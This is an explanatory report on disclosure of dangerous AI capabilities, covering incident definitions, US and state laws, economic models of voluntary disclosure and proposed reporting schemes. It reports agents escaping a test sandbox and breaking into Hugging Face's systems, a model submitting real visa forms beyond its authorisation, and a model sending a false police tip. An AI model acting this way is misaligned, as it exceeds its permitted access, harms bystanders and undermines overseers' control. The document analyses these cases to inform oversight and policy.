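# Voluntary and Mandatory Disclosure of Dangerous AI Capabilities

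## What AI developers could disclose, to whom, and under what duty

Disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities means that companies building advanced AI systems tell others what severe harm those systems could do and how they have gone wrong. It concerns a small group of companies called *frontier developers*, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Laws use numerical thresholds to define who is covered. New York's law, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), covers anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, and adds duties for those whose annual revenue, together with affiliates, exceeded $500 million. A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone mount a biological attack or breaking into computer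 networks on its own. Disclosure is *mandatory* where a law requires it and penalizes failure to disclose, and *voluntary* where no law requires it, even if the company has publicly promised it.

The developer holds the evidence of a dangerous capability, but other people bear part of the risk. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped the isolated environment OpenAI had built for the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the two models behind the agents was unreleased, so nobody outside OpenAI could have examined it beforehand. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that Hugging Face had no part in the test but was harmed anyway, and that OpenAI arguably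 had no legal duty to disclose the episode. They expect the gap in knowledge to widen, because developers will probably be the first to use their own best models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

### Capabilities, incidents and safeguards

A developer can disclose a capability that it found in testing, an incident or near miss, or the safeguards it has in place.

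*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes how developers should pass on safety information. The things to report include evidence that a model can deceive people, write malware, copy itself or instruct a user in how to synthesise a pandemic pathogen. A company's testers may find such a capability before it has caused any harm or anyone outside the company has noticed it. The finding then exists only in the company's test records, and a company that never ran the test has nothing to disclose.

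An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond what its operator had authorised. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed one that occurred during testing. It had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports a total of 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

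A definition that fits the case closely appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued that same month. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Under this definition, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. The actions need not reach anyone outside the company. Actions that an attacker induced, for instance by planting instructions in text that the agent reads, do not count as uninstructed.

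A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a network filter had stopped Anthropic's model before it reached the live website, the company would probably have had a near miss to report. Hoefer argues for collecting such events because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, not just what failed once in an accident. Usage varies, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for events that did or could have caused harm, which includes near misses.

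The definition determines how much a company has to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses, because current rules let instructive failures go unreported. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that voluntary channels generally suit lower-risk events better. It says a broad duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum is not neutral, since its members would be subject to that duty. Its concern about volume still seems sound, but limiting the duty to near misses above a stated severity would address much of it.

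Safeguards are measures meant to keep a capability from causing an incident, such as filters on a model's answers, monitoring, isolated test environments and security around the model itself. Developers usually describe them in a *system card*, the document they publish with a model describing its capabilities, tests and protections. For the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking. Arnold and Llerena list other details that outsiders still needed in July, including how hard the test environment was to escape and how long OpenAI took to notice. Without these details, the break-in could be evidence of either a remarkably capable model or a badly built test environment. Kolt and colleagues would therefore have developers report the procedures that did not work and those they chose not to adopt, as well as their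 successes.

### Who could use the information

Governments have the widest range of responses because they can compel and forbid. Kolt and colleagues imagine national-security specialists who learn of a new biological or hacking capability and then propose further tests or new controls. Reports could also help legislators write rules that fit existing systems; early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose "foundation" models. But a report helps only if its recipient can understand and act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports go to a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit.

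Another developer that learns of a weakness through disclosure can check whether its own models share it and fix it before anyone exploits it. The developer can also revise its emergency plans or its conditions for releasing a model. Independent experts in universities and civil society can test a company's claims and advise officials who lack specialist knowledge. Much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from outside government, as Arnold and Llerena note, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors joined academics in asking the useful questions.

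The public can use disclosures in more varied ways. Customers can choose another product, voters can press for regulation, and engineers can learn from other people's failures. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, was built to support that learning, and its founder argues that companies repeat mistakes because nobody keeps a collective record of them. Some members of the public need the information urgently, because an agent has already been inside their systems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says that about half of them reached an outside party. The count is his own and his company sells security services, so it is only a rough guide to scale.

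Developers cannot safely give all these audiences the same information. A full account of how a model designs a pathogen would help a terrorist as well as a biosecurity agency.

### Names, totals and channels

A company can vary how much it reveals and to whom. *Public disclosure* is available to everyone. A *confidential report* goes to a recipient who knows which company sent it and keeps the name from others. An *anonymised report* omits the details that identify its source, so a rival can learn that a certain trick defeats a certain kind of filter without learning whose filter it was. *Aggregated disclosure* combines many reports into totals or trends.

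Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that governments gain information without punishing those who looked for problems. Readers of aggregated reports can see how often agents escape their limits, but cannot tell whose controls failed or ask the company follow-up questions. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may still identify an anonymous developer from the tests it ran. They would keep anonymity for reports to other developers and outside experts, and give trusted government bodies the names.

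The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes *information sharing* from *incident reporting* by timing and direction, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Sharing is a continuing, mutual exchange among companies, and sometimes with governments, that depends heavily on trust. Reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined event has happened, and it normally runs one way. For example, a developer shares information when it informally briefs an agency on a worrying test result, and reports an incident when it notifies the agency of a break-in by a fixed deadline. Capabilities found in testing fit badly into the reporting model because no event has occurred to trigger a deadline. Unless a law specifically requires developers to disclose test results, they do so through information sharing or not at all.

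### From silence to legal duty

CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer from September 2026, found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. More general laws still require disclosure in some cases. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Misleading people is riskier than saying nothing, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems by hiding known weaknesses.

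In ad hoc disclosure, a company decides whether to disclose, when, and in how much detail. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach, given five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, was an ad hoc disclosure. A public promise limits this discretion because others can compare the company's conduct with what it promised. In September 2026, leading developers signed a White House accord on safety. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the accord's principles as voluntary, though President Trump called them "morally binding".

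Developers can also take on disclosure duties by contract. The Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information. Joining was voluntary, but the terms limit how recipients may use the information. Ordinary commercial contracts can require notification too, and participants in a US government workshop in May 2026 wanted stronger clauses on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But a contract protects only those who signed it, and a bystander whose systems an AI agent enters will usually have no contract to invoke.

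The strictest disclosure duties are laws with penalties. California's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute also encourages, but does not require, reports about models below the frontier.

Some official demands are hard to classify as voluntary or mandatory. After the visa episode, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created days earlier, declared that reporting incidents was a national security duty and not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the news from Axios, adds that the report specified no way to monitor compliance and no penalty. A developer that wants the government's goodwill may well comply, but without a penalty its disclosure remains voluntary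 in the sense defined above. The three agencies' practices followed a week later and are explicitly voluntary. As The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains, the agencies ask companies to meet existing legal duties, to share details of control incidents and near misses with two government centres and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible.

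Since 2023, disclosure has moved from voluntary promises towards legal requirements, with one large reversal. In July 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and researchers later audited whether they had done so. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to give the federal government information about training and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies undertook to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's governor signed SB 53 the following month, and CalMatters (2025) reported that it would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks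 from 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Congress has not followed. In late November 2026, Tam's *United States* still described the federal approach as largely voluntary, with several bipartisan bills pending. The Super Intelligence Force, which is considering mandatory reporting, is due to give the president its recommendations by early February 2027.

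### Four costs of speaking

Kolt and colleagues name four drawbacks that deter developers from disclosing. They arrived at the list by reasoning and did not measure how much each drawback matters. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind. The list is best read as an informed account of what companies are likely to mind.

One risk of disclosure is the loss of trade secrets. A useful description of a failure usually includes details about the system that failed, so competitors may learn from incident logs how a model works or what an upcoming one will be able to do. Withholding technical details from competitors reduces this risk, but they may need those details to fix the same fault in their own systems.

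Disclosure can also harm a developer's reputation. Arnold and Llerena observe that while reporting stays voluntary, companies that offer information face closer scrutiny than companies that cooperate less. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed, among other things, that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticised the delay of about two months. A faster warning would have softened the criticism, but a developer that never looked for the tip would probably have faced none.

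Legal liability discourages candour more than anything else. Hoefer observes that a good incident report records exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are the same facts a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to establish. Kolt and colleagues propose a *safe harbour*, a rule that shields a company from some liability for what it reports in good faith. They also warn that a company required to hand over its test results may test less rigorously. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for the tests, so that a company cannot avoid the duty to disclose by not looking for dangerous capabilities.

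The remaining deterrent is that a developer that discloses takes on risks its competitors do not. It might accept some embarrassment and legal risk if every rival did too, but still refuse to go first, because the customers and investors it frightens can move to a company that has said nothing. Anonymity only partly helps, because the reporting company still uses staff time and creates a record that a court might demand. A law that binds every developer addresses this deterrent most directly, though it can leave the other three in place.

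## Economic theory and laboratory experiments on voluntary disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have asked whether a seller who knows something unwelcome about a product will tell buyers. They first concluded that, under certain conditions, every seller except the very worst discloses what it knows, even without a legal requirement. This is more hopeful than the list of deterrents from Kolt and colleagues would suggest. Frontier developers do not meet all of the conditions for this result, but the theory can still help predict how much they will withhold when a particular condition fails.

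### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the result by essentially the same argument. Milgrom describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and earns more when the buyer purchases more. He can report or conceal each piece but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can check it in a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and interprets his report accordingly.

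To apply this to AI, suppose many developers have each measured the safety of their own model. The result, *v*, is a number between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe), and every value is equally common. Customers, investors and officials cannot see a developer's *v* unless the developer publishes it, and they reward each developer according to how safe they expect its model to be. A developer that publishes therefore receives *v*, and one that stays silent receives the average *v* of all the silent developers.

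Suppose everyone is silent at first. The average result is 0.5, so a silent developer earns 0.5, and every developer with a result above 0.5 does better by publishing. Once they publish, the silent developers' results range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. Now every developer between 0.25 and 0.5 does better by publishing too, which lowers the payoff from silence to 0.125. After five rounds only about 3% of developers are still silent, and the process continues until only the developer at 0 is left, who gains nothing by publishing. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

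The same result takes one line of algebra. If the silent developers are those below some threshold *t*, their average is *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so

*t* = *t*/2,

and the only solution is *t* = 0.

The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to withhold nothing. Milgrom also mentions a regulated firm that tries to sway its regulator by choosing which data to hand over. An AI developer briefing a government is in a similar position.

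The argument holds only if disclosure is free and truthful. The audience must also know that the developer has a result and draw the right conclusion from silence, and everyone must agree on which results are good. Milgrom acknowledges that these are strong assumptions. In his model, the buyer can verify each fact about the product and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." A frontier developer cannot easily prove that statement. Outsiders can repeat some tests on a model once it is public, but they cannot search the company's records for a test that its system card leaves out.

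Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the available facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. Suppose a developer runs thirty tests and its readers can absorb only five. Its system card will report the five best results, perhaps with complete accuracy, and readers should assume that the other twenty-five are no better than the weakest of these.

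In another possible outcome, the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom sets this outcome aside because a buyer acting in his own interest would not ignore precise information that bears on his decision. That is reasonable for someone buying a machine, but less obviously right for members of the public who receive the results of a biosecurity test and do not know how to interpret them.

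### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983, the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure costs nothing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of seminar slides on Verrecchia's article, describes a manager who decides whether to release information that will move the market price of an asset. The manager releases the information only if it is good enough, and the cost of disclosure creates this threshold.

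In the example with AI developers, let publishing cost an amount *c*, whatever the result. A developer that publishes now receives *v* − *c*. Silence still earns the average of the silent group, *t*/2. The developer at the threshold is indifferent when

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

With a cost of 0.2, the 40% of developers below 0.4 stay silent. Their average is 0.2, and a developer at 0.4 that publishes keeps 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it does equally well either way. If the cost reaches 0.5, no developer publishes.

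The audience learns less from this silence than from silence in the original model, because the silent group now includes developers with middling results who would have published if it had been cheaper. An outsider who assumes that every silent developer is dangerous will be wrong about many of them, and the published results are an unusually safe sample.

The assumption that disclosure has a cost clearly fits AI developers. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, a 1986 accounting paper, defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. A description of how a safeguard failed can easily meet that definition if it helps a competitor or a plaintiff.

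The assumption of a constant cost fits less well, because legal and reputational costs tend to rise as the finding gets worse. If the cost of publishing is instead 0.4(1 − *v*), which is zero for a perfectly safe result and 0.4 for the worst one, the average cost is still 0.2, but the threshold rises from 0.40 to about 0.44. The change is small, but the additional developers who stay silent have below-average results, which are the results other people most need.

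In this model, halving the cost of disclosure from 0.2 to 0.1 also halves the share of companies that stay silent, to 20%. A safe harbour would lower this cost, and so would anonymity if it really protected the company.

A legal penalty makes silence more expensive instead. Let *f* be the expected penalty, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover the concealment. The threshold becomes 2(*c* − *f*), so silence disappears only when the expected penalty is at least as large as the cost of disclosure. If the authorities discover one concealment in four, the fine has to be at least four times that cost. A fine equal to the cost would leave 30% of developers silent in the example, compared with 40% under no law. The chance of detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. The calculation leaves out the other damage a company suffers when a hidden result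 is discovered, so it somewhat understates what a law can do.

### Hiding among companies that have not tested

Unravelling can also stop because the audience does not know which companies have anything to disclose. Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, analysed this case in 1985. A silent company may be hiding a bad result or may have no result, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Take 100 developers, half of whom have tested their models. Disclosure is free again. The 50 developers that have not tested must stay silent, and their models have an average safety of 0.5. Of the 50 that have tested, those below the threshold *t* stay silent too. There are 50*t* of them, with an average of *t*/2. The average across everyone who is silent is therefore

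(25 + 25*t*²) / (50 + 50*t*).

A tested developer publishes if its result is better than this average, so the threshold *t* must equal the average. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

About 21 of the 50 tested developers stay silent and 29 publish. The silent 21 have a true average safety of about 0.21, but the audience assumes 0.41 because it cannot tell them apart from the developers that never tested. The audience therefore underrates the untested developers, whose true average is 0.5. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) describe the same mechanism in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, a study of firms that can investigate their products before selling them. Firms with bad news can "ride on the coattails" of firms that know nothing.

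More testing reduces the problem slowly. If *p* is the share of developers that have tested, the same steps give

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

When 90% have tested, 24% of them still stay silent. When 99% have tested, 9% do.

Whether this describes frontier developers depends on the test. The large companies are known to check their models for hacking and biological capabilities before release, so readers would notice if a system card omitted the subject. Outsiders know much less about tests on unreleased models or tests for dangers that few people have thought of. Before July 2026, for example, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about the hacking test that ended at Hugging Face, so few outsiders could have asked for its results.

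Developers that have not tested would like to prove it, because the audience unfairly thinks less of them for their silence. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they cannot, because a private auditor has no reliable way to establish that a firm does not know something. They add that a government is better placed to do so because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. It is easier to prove that a developer has tested. If developers announced each test before they ran it, the audience would know who had a result, and silence afterwards would again count against them. A rule requiring companies to publish a list of their tests would therefore lead them to disclose some results too, even if the rule did not mention results.

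Costs and uncertainty together reduce disclosure more than either does alone. If half of the developers have tested and publishing costs 0.2, the threshold for publishing rises to about 0.63, and only 19 of the 100 developers publish anything.

### How people interpret silence

Even when disclosure is free and everyone knows the company has a result, the audience must still draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple laboratory game to test whether people do this. A sender with private information decides whether to disclose it, and a receiver then takes an action. Senders also stated how they expected receivers to act, and receivers stated what they thought a silent sender was hiding, which made it possible to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless choices.

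Suppose that in a game of this kind the private information is a whole number from 1 to 5, the receiver tries to guess it, and the sender wants the guess to be high. The theory predicts that a sender with a 5 reports it. A sender with a 4 then has to report too, or the receiver will guess something lower, and so on down to 2. A receiver who follows this reasoning guesses 1 whenever the sender is silent. If receivers instead guess 3, the average of all five numbers, senders with a 1 or a 2 gain by saying nothing. The silent senders' numbers then average 1.5, half of what the receivers guess.

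Unravelling was incomplete in the experiment. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. This was mainly a mistake in their beliefs, since receivers acted largely in line with what they believed.

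Receivers who did not get repeated feedback were not suspicious enough of silent senders. Someone who keeps finding out what silent senders were hiding has a chance to correct this error. People who follow AI companies rarely get that chance, because a dangerous capability may never cause an incident, and if it does, the cause may not become public for months.

Even a few trusting people in the audience can allow many developers to stay silent. Suppose the 100 developers in the earlier example have now all tested and can publish for free. A share *n* of the audience treats a silent developer as average, at 0.5, and everyone else reasons correctly. The threshold for publishing is then *n*/(1 + *n*). If a third of the audience is trusting, a quarter of developers stay silent. If the whole audience is trusting, half of developers stay silent.

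Laboratory games usually rely on students who play for modest sums, which limits what the results can show about companies. They are good evidence that people misread silence even when there is no technical language and no doubt about what counts as good news. The same people would probably not do better with a system card. The games are weaker evidence about how much a frontier developer would withhold, because a developer has lawyers, continuing relationships with regulators and far more to lose than a student. Professional investors and specialist officials may also be more suspicious than the receivers in the experiment. The finding about senders probably applies better to companies. If students with little practice could predict how their audience would react, a company with a communications department probably can too.

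### Different audiences, different news

The models described so far assume that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news, but people often disagree about this when the news concerns dangerous capabilities. A test showing that an AI model can break into computer networks will worry an official, but it may impress a customer who wants the strongest programming tool. A developer may be happy to publish the capability but reluctant to publish that its safeguards failed to contain it. Published material would then report impressive abilities much more often than failures of control, even if every developer were honest.

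The weakest point in applying the product-safety models to AI is that the people who reward the developer may not be the people in danger. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the buyers suffer the harm, so they pay less for a product they believe to be risky. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that harmed it. When the victims are bystanders, customers may not penalize a developer at all for not disclosing, and the pressure to disclose has to come from governments, investors or public opinion.

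Voluntary disclosure can do harm when the audience is hostile. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a game in which an AI system helps a defender against an attacker. The defender is either strong or weak, and the attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The AI system knows how strong the defender is and can reveal it publicly in a way the attacker can check. When the defender is strong, revealing this makes sense because the attacker's best response is not to attack. But if strong defenders always reveal their strength, the attacker can infer from silence that a defender is weak. The paper proves that in some of these games the defender does worse on average with the informed AI than without it. The defender could avoid this loss if the AI committed in advance to reveal nothing about the defender's strength.

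That game concerns an AI system's messages rather than what companies should publish, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Unravelling would inform thieves as well as customers. If every developer with strong protection against theft published the details, thieves would know to attack the developers that stayed silent. A confidential report to a government avoids this problem because thieves never see who was silent.

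*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a related decision, the responsible release of a frontier model, and applies the model to real releases. Its inputs include the players' costs and the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed together, which the paper varies from one to three. The game also needs rates for the AI models' capabilities. Nobody can observe these rates directly, so the paper has a panel of language models estimate them from benchmark results. All the panellists run on GPT-5.1, so that no model judges itself. The estimated rates for defensive capabilities are among the inputs that drive the results, so the conclusions are only as reliable as the panel. Neither of these 2026 papers addresses a developer's decision whether to disclose a troubling test result.

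### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring firms to disclose all their test results, which would stop them from withholding bad ones, can discourage testing. A firm that may withhold bad results can test with little risk, because it will publish only the good ones. Under a duty to disclose, it has to publish both, so the test is worth less to the firm and fewer firms will pay for it.

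To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that 50 of the 100 developers can test their models at a cost of 0.1 each, the other 50 would have to pay 0.6, and publishing is free. With no duty to disclose, only the first 50 run the test, and silence earns 0.41, as in the earlier example. A tested developer receives its own result or 0.41, whichever is higher, which averages about 0.59. Testing therefore gains a developer about 0.17, which is more than the 0.1 it costs the first group but less than the 0.6 it would cost the second.

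Now suppose that developers must publish every result they have, and that they obey. A silent developer has then not tested, so the audience gives it the overall average of 0.5. A developer that tests also receives 0.5 on average, because good and bad results balance out. Testing therefore brings in nothing extra on average and costs 0.1, so no developer tests, and the public learns no results, down from 29 before the duty to publish.

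The contrast is even sharper when testing is free, a case that Matthews and Postlewaite examined in a 1985 article cited by Polinsky and Shavell. With no duty to disclose, every developer in the example tests, since it can always hide a bad result. The audience knows this and treats silence as a sign of a bad result, so unraveling is complete. With a duty, a developer gains nothing on average by testing, and a risk-averse one will prefer not to know. The audience can then believe that a silent developer is ignorant, because the law would have forced it to reveal anything it had found.

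The example exaggerates the danger in some respects. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information keeps some value under a duty to disclose, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. A developer can also repair a fault that it discovers. Frontier developers have to measure much of what their models can do anyway, to build and sell them. They are most likely to drop tests that serve only to find severe dangers, such as a long and expensive study of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen.

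Polinsky and Shavell prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better, depending on whether the additional testing under voluntary disclosure is worth more than the bad news that firms suppress. They could not find a simple rule for telling which case applies. Firms may test too little under mandatory disclosure because they capture only part of the benefit. When demand is linear, a test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Allowing firms to hide bad results makes up for some of this shortfall, but leaves buyers uninformed when they most need the information.

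In an earlier article, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concludes instead that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers should have to disclose. He distinguishes information that has social value from mere foreknowledge, which only helps its owner make a better deal. Testing in the example with 100 developers produces mere foreknowledge. The average reward is 0.5 whether or not anyone tests, so testing only moves rewards from some developers to others, and the money spent on it is wasted. Real safety tests have social value because the developer can use the results to strengthen its safeguards, and outsiders can use them to prepare. Society would lose some of that value if a disclosure law reduced such testing.

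### Requiring the tests too

One reply is that the law can require testing as well as disclosure of the results. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle, writing that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it would be desirable to require firms to disclose everything they know. The four possible rules compare as follows for the 100 developers.

| Rule | Developers that test | Results the public learns | Total cost of testing |
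|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 50 | 29 | 5 |
| Disclose any result you have | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test if it is cheap, and disclose | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Everyone tests and discloses | 100 | 100 | 35 |

The third rule looks like the best value, since it costs as much as having no duty and yields 21 more results. But under this rule the government has to know which developers can test cheaply, and developers have a reason to claim that they cannot. Polinsky and Shavell also note that regulators do not observe what testing costs a firm. The fourth rule does not require this information, but it costs seven times as much. That may still be worth paying for a severe danger, particularly if the law covers only a handful of wealthy companies.

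Regulators must also specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples of how narrow such rules can be. Bicycle manufacturers must test whether the brakes work for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for thirty minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. A similar rule for AI might list questions about known pathogens and miss a danger that nobody had foreseen when officials wrote the rule. The result would also depend on how hard the testers tried, since a model may fail with one set of instructions and tools and succeed with another. A company could therefore satisfy the rule with a weak test and truthfully report that it found no dangerous capabilities.

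The minimum testing requirements that Arnold and Llerena propose are therefore sensible, but developers will always have discretion over whether to run tests that the law does not specify. A duty to disclose makes those additional tests less attractive.

Polinsky and Shavell compare how liability for harm affects these incentives under two legal rules. Under *negligence*, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless. Firms therefore take enough care to avoid paying, buyers still bear the remaining risk, and the argument about disclosure and testing stays the same. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Buyers expect full compensation and no longer need to know the risk, so in the basic model it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory.

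However, if people can protect themselves, a strictly liable firm has an incentive to disclose even bad news, because their precautions reduce the damages it must pay. This is attractive for AI because a developer that would have to compensate the victims of a rogue agent has a reason to warn them early. But the incentive depends on the developer being able to pay. No company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic, so the incentive to warn is weakest for the most severe harms, where warnings are most needed.

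### Sharing among rivals

Developers could also tell each other what they find, but they face a *collective-action problem*. Although they would all gain from cooperating, each does better by leaving the work to others, because it can benefit from its rivals' reports without the burden of producing its own.

Suppose there are five developers. A developer that prepares and shares a safety report loses 3 in staff time and competitive advantage, and each of the other four gains 1. If all five share, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net gain of 1. But a developer that stops sharing still gains 4 from the others' reports and loses nothing. The same reasoning applies to every developer, so nobody shares and nobody gains. This is the *free-rider* problem, and it arises even if all five care about safety, as long as each can get the others' reports without contributing.

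Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive any. In the example, a developer that stops sharing would now lose the 4 it would have received, so it is better off contributing. They would also limit what rivals see. Participants would exchange information about risks, harms and safeguards, while commercially sensitive details of how companies build their models would go only to governments. A developer would then give up less by reporting, though they admit that the two kinds of information are hard to separate. A technique for keeping a model under control, for example, is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model a good product.

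Reciprocity works best when members have similar things to offer. The company with the most advanced model may learn little from companies behind it. If each of its four rivals' reports is worth only 0.5 to the leader, it gains 2, loses 3 and does better by leaving. The remaining four then gain 3 and lose 3, so they get no net benefit from continuing. The scheme can thus lose its most valuable member first and the rest soon after. Members could prevent this by bearing part of the leader's loss, or a government could make participation a condition of something the leader wants.

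The rule also needs someone to judge what counts as a contribution. A developer could submit a few harmless findings, withhold the serious ones and still collect everyone else's reports. Its rivals could not verify that it had reported everything. A scheme could require reports on particular tests or kinds of failure, so that members would at least notice a missing report. Near misses would still be easy to leave out, since often only the company concerned knows they happened.

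## Voluntary reporting schemes for AI developers: proposed designs and channels in use

Two proposals from 2024 describe in detail how an AI developer could share what it knows without making it public. Neither has been fully implemented. The channels that companies and governments have opened are narrower, and their published terms include few of the rules the proposals rely on to keep participants honest.

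### Sorting information by recipient

The reciprocity rule is part of a larger framework in which Kolt and colleagues divide safety information into three categories. *Development and deployment* covers how a company builds its models, including training runs still under way, and what people use them for. *Risks and harms* covers test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities. *Mitigations* covers safeguards and internal procedures. Governments would receive all three, while independent experts and contributing developers would receive only the last two.

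An appendix on cybersecurity shows roughly how the information would be divided. Only governments would learn which data centres a developer uses for training, or which known flaws remain in the software it depends on. Rivals and outside experts would learn much else, including how the developer's defences held up when testers attacked them and whether anyone had stolen or leaked a model. Kolt and colleagues think this division largely resolves concerns about commercial secrets. A developer might disagree, since competitors could learn a lot about its security practices from a complete report on a stolen model.

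Recipients must also meet certain conditions. A government body should be able to protect sensitive information, understand it, and act on it impartially, with adequate money and legal authority. Few agencies meet all these conditions, and Kolt and colleagues expect governments to need considerable time to build the capacity. Outside experts need strong information security and a habit of looking for ways a system could fail or be abused. These conditions matter because, under the biology appendix, experts and rival developers would receive the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen.

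One event would therefore produce several reports. If a customer used a model to break into a hospital's network, the national cybersecurity agency would receive a full account naming the developer. Other developers would learn how the customer misused the model and which safeguard failed, but nothing about the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data, and perhaps not whose model it was. A biosecurity agency might receive nothing, because developers could also limit reports to the parts of government that need them.

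The framework does not specify when a developer should report. A deadline set a fixed number of days before release is easy to check, but it would not cover a model during months of internal use before that. A deadline that starts when a model crosses a capability threshold would cover that period, if somebody has defined the threshold and the company has tested the model against it.

### Paying a deposit for good behaviour

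Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit to the scheme together, so that they don't wait for each other to go first. Each developer could pay a sum before joining and get it back in instalments as long as it took part in good faith. They do not say how large the payment should be, who would hold it or who would judge good faith.

If honestly reporting a bad finding costs a developer $20 million and one in four concealed findings are detected, the deposit, like a fine, has to be at least $80 million to deter concealment. Returning the deposit in instalments weakens this incentive. If the scheme repays the $80 million in four equal yearly parts, only $20 million remains in the fourth year, and the expected loss from concealing a finding drops to $5 million. The scheme would have to keep most of the deposit until the end or ask for a new one. Large developers could afford that, but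 they could also decline to join.

Kolt and colleagues propose further tools for governments that write the framework into law, including a safe harbour modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. A voluntary scheme has no good substitute for a safe harbour, because developers can promise not to sue each other over what they share, but that promise does not bind an injured customer or a prosecutor.

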